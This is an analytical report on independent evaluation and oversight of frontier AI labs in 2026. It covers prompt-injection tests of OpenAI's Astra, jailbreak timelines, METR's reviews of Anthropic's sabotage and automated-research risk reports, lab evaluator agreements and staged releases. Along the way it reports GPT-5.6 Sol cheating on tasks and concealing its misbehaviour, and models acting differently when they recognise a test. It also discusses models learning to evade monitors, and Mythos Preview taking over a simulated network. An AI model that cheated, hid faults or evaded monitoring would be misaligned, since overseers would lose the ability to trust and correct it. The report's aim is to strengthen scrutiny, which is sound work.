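AISI's capability tests leave out the protections that customers encounter, so those need separate testing. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested Astra's protections using indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and obey. The instructions might tell the agent to steal data or make an unauthorised payment.

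Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that attackers who got 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 15 attempts in each of 100 such scenarios could still expect to succeed in eight or nine of them.

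The attacks came from contests held in or before April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them had presumably not studied Astra. An attacker who can probe the finished product and adapt may succeed more often. The test also covers only prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Resistance to it does not show whether the model would refuse a user who wanted help with hacking.

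A safeguards test is useful mainly as a measure of how much effort an attacker needs, because it can rarely show that no attacker will succeed. In a report covering two years of research, AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Claude Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, though the model was suspended anyway.

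### A review of the lab's argument: Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also examine the lab's reasoning without running many new tests. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, with a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. In 2026 it reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market.

METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, seeing an unredacted version from 11 February and a revised version from 3 March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since they had missed some mildly misaligned behaviour and could have missed more. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

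The other argument was that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to be dangerous. METR began reviewing this argument on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster progress, and the questions from the staff survey, which supplied the main evidence. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked during the sabotage review.

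In the survey, 16 employees were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their replies and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since they might feel pressure to back down. It saw no sign, however, that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

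METR's wider objection was to the argument itself. A lab that rules out AI fully replacing researchers has not ruled out a dangerous speedup in research, which might still happen if AI ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

Anthropic agreed to some changes. METR expected the revised report to make the missing answer clear, and removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The correction made the evidence more accurate but did not fix the survey. METR says in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own measurements and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

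In both cases, METR based part of its confidence on what had happened after release. A reviewer working before release has no such record, and would have to ask the lab for more evidence or accept a less certain answer.

### Reviewing the labs instead of a model

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March, independently of any particular launch. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the labs could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each lab gave METR access to its internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

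METR then wrote a private report for each lab. The labs approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The labs saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. In a published redaction statement, METR said the labs had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

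The statement is useful because readers can otherwise only guess what is missing. But METR decided what counted as important, which it said was a subjective judgement. Each lab could also leave without any announcement until it had approved information for the report, so readers know that four labs finished the process but not whether another dropped out before that point.

METR reviews labs periodically, so it can examine models that customers may never use, and the labs have less reason to rush it because no launch depends on the review. But a report about February and March gives little information about a model that a lab finishes in June. A lab that wants outsiders to accept a particular release still needs someone to review that model.

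### Limits that more access would not remove

Some problems would remain even if labs gave reviewers everything they asked for. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results get less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

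Real-world experience is also inconclusive. Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted. The tests may exaggerate the danger, but GPT-5.5's safeguards may also have worked, or attackers may not yet have learned to use it well.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI named as the main limitation of its Astra results. Testers tend to look for failures they have seen before. AISI said that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing how models behave, but that spotting new kinds of failure was still an "urgent and open technical question".

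Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and advised the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that reviewers need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have had contact with the labs. More money can pay for more staff and computers, but it takes longer to train someone who can judge whether a test result reflects the model's ability or a flaw in the test.

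Evaluations are still useful because they can provide evidence that a lab's promises cannot. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said their results were some of the best evidence the industry had about the safety of its models. Mallen thought they had produced fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond the task they are given.

### What a clean result allows anyone to say

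After a clean review, a lab can say that named people tested a named version for a stated time, with stated access, and did not find a particular problem. This claim is stronger if the reviewers had found similar problems in other models, since that shows their methods work. To judge what a clean report is worth, outsiders need to know how often the reviewers would have caught a bad model.

The number of runs sets a limit too. Suppose that a model fails at random in a fixed share of runs, p, and that testers see no failures in n runs. The highest failure rate that fits this result at the 95% confidence level is the value of p for which

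(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes ten test runs without failing, reviewers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 26%. After 300 such runs, they can be 95% confident that it is below about 1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble the test, which they often don't.

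A test result with a few visible faults can be more reassuring than one with none. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some comfort from how overt this behaviour was. If OpenAI could catch and report these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

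Favorable results also differ in how long they stay reliable. If a model falls far short on a well-designed capability test, a lab can reasonably rely on the result for a while, though better tools and bigger budgets can get more out of the same model. A safeguards test that finds no problems is reliable for less time, because attackers will keep trying after the testers leave. Approval of a risk argument holds only while the lab's models and working practices resemble the ones the reviewers examined.

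These results do not justify a lab in saying that its model is safe or that the reviewers approved the release. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 evaluation as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. However, a single well-documented case can justify a firm statement that a model is capable of something worrying. For example, Mythos Preview's first takeover of AISI's simulated network was enough to show that the model could do it.

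## Independence: who chooses and pays reviewers, and who controls publication

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition in a note at the top of the report. The published report still described the model's cheating, so OpenAI did not insist on a flattering account. But readers cannot tell whether METR would have written anything differently if it had not needed OpenAI's approval.

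A reviewer can be honest and skilled and still depend on the company under review. Five questions help to measure that dependence:

1. Who selects the reviewer?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who sets the scope, meaning the questions the reviewer investigates and the systems it can see?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What happens to employees who talk to the reviewer?

### Lessons from banks, auditors and aircraft makers

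Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them, because they have a legal right to be there. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

A company that selects its own reviewer may prefer a lenient one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives building trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards as one reason for inviting outside experts, and a harsh reviewer might not build that trust. A lab could also try several reviewers in secret and publish only the most favorable result.

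In the earlier example with invented numbers, one model in ten is unacceptably risky, and a reviewer flags 70% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. If a lab secretly tries three such reviewers, whose mistakes are unrelated, and needs only one clean report, a risky model's chance of getting one rises from 30% with a single reviewer to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The chance that a model with a clean report is risky rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. A lab can make shopping for a clean report much harder by naming its reviewers before they start, as OpenAI did in November.

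Payment can compromise a reviewer too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts. An AI evaluator that does other business with a lab faces the same conflict.

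Reviewers also need employees who will speak openly. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee investigating the 737 MAX cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the agency. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

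### The September pledges and the negotiations that followed

In September, Amodei proposed that every lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the lab trained its models. The proposal was part of his case for slower AI development, but he committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other labs did. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

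As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time.

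Labs have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a good idea about training could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. If each could work with only one lab at a time, some labs would end up with weak reviewers, and nobody could repeat METR's comparison of four labs over the same month.

Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract containing language that labs already use, which says evaluators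 may need a lab's consent to publish confidential information.

In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators had asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. On 14 October METR added more specific requests, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of access.

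A lab can also influence a report without using any formal power. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

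METR and Redwood acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls. The worry was reasonable, because nobody could have made OpenAI let them in. But a regulator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh developers' willingness to invite outsiders against the public's need to know. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

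### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They did not receive access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

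Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

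METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review, according to a Reuters story that NDTV republished. Starting a new evaluator on a small job is sensible, since the evaluator might mishandle secrets. But the evaluator then has to please Anthropic to reach a tier where it can criticise the company without permission.

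METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, was an early example of how redaction works in practice. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

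METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one. METR's conclusions still reached the public, and anyone who trusts its judgement can use them. Readers would be worse off if Anthropic could suppress a warning altogether, because a clean report could then be worthless, as in the earlier arithmetic.

The redactions in this report appear broader than the October announcement implied. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but the announcement described only a few narrow categories. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, so the work must have begun before the announcement. The difference may be due to terms agreed earlier. If as much evidence is redacted from METR's later reports, Anthropic will not have kept its promise of narrow redactions.

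### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave each of them a particular subject instead of general access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro describe the assignments:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
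- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

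Under its published terms, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training records, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable.

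Apollo faces an extra restriction on anything it learns by talking to employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, but gives OpenAI considerable power over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

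OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). This rule would give an employee who wants to report a problem with a manager good reason not to contact the assessors.

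| | Anthropic and METR (15 October) | OpenAI and its four assessors (16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee but uses access and tokens that Anthropic supplies | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power |
| Who sets the scope? | METR has broad access, apart from customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Each assessor has an agreed subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
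| Who controls publication? | METR publishes without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| What about staff who talk? | Anthropic encourages them to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff, and needs confirmation or other evidence to publish what they tell it |

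### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. METR's work at Anthropic, which relied partly on staff interviews and Slack polls, supports her view.

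Tomek Korbak, who worked with outside evaluators at OpenAI before the company dismissed him, wrote that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody had forced it to. But he noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise, and he took this as a sign of retreat.

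OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila also said assessors could ask to talk to employees not on the approved lists. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A narrow scope has some advantages. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicted in Global Security Mag that METR's six-person team at Anthropic would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that it can reach a useful answer in four months. METR can choose its own searches and experiments within OpenAI's largest training run.

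Even so, the critics are right about the promise. Most employees can talk to colleagues without permission and read the company's internal messages. OpenAI also approved the subjects, so there may be no outsider looking for problems in other areas. Its terms improve on those for GPT-5.6, when its communications team had to approve METR's post, but Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what both companies promised in September.

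### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts on 8 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

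Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also feared that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

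OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what the researchers shared or with whom.

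The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it, if the researchers shared more than company policy allowed because they thought their work with outsiders required it. The effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right, because they know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR says he lost that job for doing it, and they don't know what he is supposed to have done wrong.

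Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR was also among the four organisations OpenAI named in November.

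Existing law offers employees in this position limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it does not list non-profit evaluators as protected recipients. A lab could fill part of this gap with a written rule on what staff may tell reviewers and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. OpenAI's approved lists may give the people on them some of this security, but they do little for everyone else.

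### Who pays

METR does not accept compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems, so it would lose no fees by criticising a lab. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could not easily buy that access, because much of its work concerns models that are not on sale.

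Personal ties can also make a reviewer less independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside from reviewing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who are generally considered to have a conflict if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

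Such rules would be hard to apply because so few people in the field have the necessary skills. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If METR excluded everyone with friends at a lab, it might have too few people left to do the work. It could more easily keep people off reviews of companies where they have close ties, and publish how it makes those decisions.

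Commercial evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is preparing to evaluate Anthropic's models and test whether they behave as intended. Accenture also sells services based on Claude, and under a joint plan, it and Anthropic would each commit at least $1 billion. A damning report from Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company, much as a refusal to approve Enron's accounts could have hurt Andersen's consulting business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. To earn that trust, Faculty would need Anthropic to give it freedom to publish, and Accenture would have to keep the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from its sales to Anthropic.

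A lab might also want to buy its reviewer. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but they are less useful as a check on the company because their main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

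### What law could add

The White House accord that six companies signed in September does little to make reviewers independent. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, with no instructions on how to carry it out. Signatories can choose their own reviewers and agree on almost any terms with them. A lab could apparently meet its commitment by using a reviewer who needs the lab's permission to publish.

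Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. Because evaluators are scarce, a company might be able to use the second exception often. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code gives signatories a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

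California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The following year, state Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. In its original form, the bill would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but to encourage it, the bill would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits.

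That reward could also attract labs to the most lenient certifier. If several approved bodies competed for customers, each would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals, and people harmed by a badly certified model would find it harder to win compensation. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax body, but might not discover the problem until after an accident.

Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to register with a state agency and let people report them for misconduct. This would make it easier to tell which evaluators deserve trust, but the bill would not by itself require labs to hire one.

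The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in Congress in November would have the National Security Agency carry out reviews, so a lab could not choose a friendlier reviewer or refuse to take part. But the agency is poorly suited to informing the public because much of its work is classified. A lab's customers might learn that a model had passed but not what the agency had tested.

Government reviewers can lose their independence too. Boeing's regulator had legal authority over the company but still let Boeing employees do much of the certification. Political appointees might suppress findings, as critics fear could happen at CAISSI. They might also treat a company harshly because it had quarrelled with them, as some people suspected in the Fable 5 case.

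Rigid rules are a second danger, because tests go out of date. If a law had required AISI's Zero Energy simulation, labs would now be judged by a test that no longer separates the strongest models. Legislators would have to amend the law to change the test, probably more slowly than labs produce new models.

These are good reasons to limit what a law prescribes, but they don't remove the problem with voluntary review. A lab that expects embarrassing results can decline, or limit the reviewer to a narrow subject where it expects to do well. Even a willing lab can impose stricter terms after an incident, when outsiders most need access. Anthropic has given METR unusually strong rights, but no law prevents it from withdrawing them, and its competitors have no duty to match them.

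The most useful law would set the conditions for review and leave the choice of tests to the reviewers. It could give them a right to see relevant evidence and publish their conclusions, and protect employees who talk to them. It could also take the choice of reviewer away from a lab's executives. After Enron collapsed, listed companies still paid for their own audits, but Congress required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. Congress also created a public board to inspect audit firms and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

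A similar system for AI would need more evaluators than there are now. A regulator assigning reviewers to labs today would choose from much the same short list that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and many people on it would have friends or former colleagues at the labs.

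## Staged release

In a staged release, a lab makes a model available in steps and decides between steps whether to continue. Evaluators are scarce, but early users can also find problems before everyone has access. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the intervals are for work such as monitoring malicious use and studying possible harms. Substantial research of this kind generally takes weeks, months or years.

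Labs stage releases in three ways. They can stage by model size, giving the public a smaller, weaker version first. They can stage by user group, giving the full model to selected organisations and adding others later. Or they can stage by function, offering the model to everyone but blocking some of its abilities, such as advanced hacking.

A marketing preview can look like a staged release from outside, because companies also show new products to a few customers to build demand. A preview is marketing if nothing the company could learn would make it postpone the wider release.

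### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a smaller version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position in May and adopted what it called a "staged release". OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

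Between steps, OpenAI wanted to learn how people used the smaller versions and what outside researchers would find in the full model. In August it named four universities and institutes that were studying the full model, which was still unreleased. Cornell University was examining how easily the model's text misled people, and the Middlebury Institute was examining how terrorists and extremists might misuse it. The University of Oregon was looking for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether statistical methods could detect text from the model after it was trained further. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change that plan.

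In Cornell's survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

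Cornell and Middlebury could have studied the full model even if OpenAI had released nothing to the public. The public steps mainly provided evidence about real-world misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. OpenAI had also not said what findings from a partner would lead it to cancel the last step. Middlebury's result was the kind that might have led it to cancel, but OpenAI went ahead.

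Many AI researchers resented OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, because they could not reproduce its results without the code and training details. Yet by August two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had replicated the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had also replicated it. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a full example of one.

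A waiting period can become pointless if even one rival group publishes its model's weights. Still, OpenAI's example persuaded some others to be careful. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar approach, and both held back the largest versions of their models for a time.

Leaks can also end a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

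### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later became known for a different approach called iterative deployment, which means releasing new models frequently so that society can adapt to AI in small steps. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write rules. He also thought that labs learn things from real use that they cannot predict, and that it is better to learn them while the stakes are low.

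In a staged release, the lab holds back a model until it has learned something about that model. With iterative deployment, the lab can release each model to everyone at once and apply what it learns to the next one.

Altman's argument works well for faults that do little damage and are easy to fix, such as a chatbot that is rude to customers. It works less well for hacking skills, because people may first learn of the danger from a serious attack. Frequent releases may also leave people too little time to adapt between them. But a lab that released nothing for years might surprise everyone with a much larger jump in capability.

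### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

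Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to develop better safeguards, test them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, and eventually release other models as capable as Mythos to the public. Meanwhile, its partners could fix their software.

By 22 May the partners had discovered more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

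Fixing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or 62%, were that serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The benefit of a head start is therefore limited by how many flaws people can fix in that time.

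The White House had objected to Anthropic's earlier plan to add 70 organisations. On 2 June, after several weeks of working with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that general release still had to wait because it required "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

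A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Outside testers had already spent weeks on its safeguards, so safeguards existed when Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop them. Anthropic may have considered them unproven until the testing was over. But it had not published the result it was waiting for, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week.

Anthropic still restricts access to its current model, although the original project has ended, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which now includes the Glasswing members.

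### The charge that withholding is marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can bring a company a lot of free publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

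Schneier's claim about Mythos's abilities is hard to reconcile with AISI's April results, though GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic also had plausible explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and some fix flaws without announcing it.

The lack of detail is a better objection, but Anthropic could not publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it has not changed since April. This lets outsiders eventually catch a false claim, though in May they still had to take much of the report on trust.

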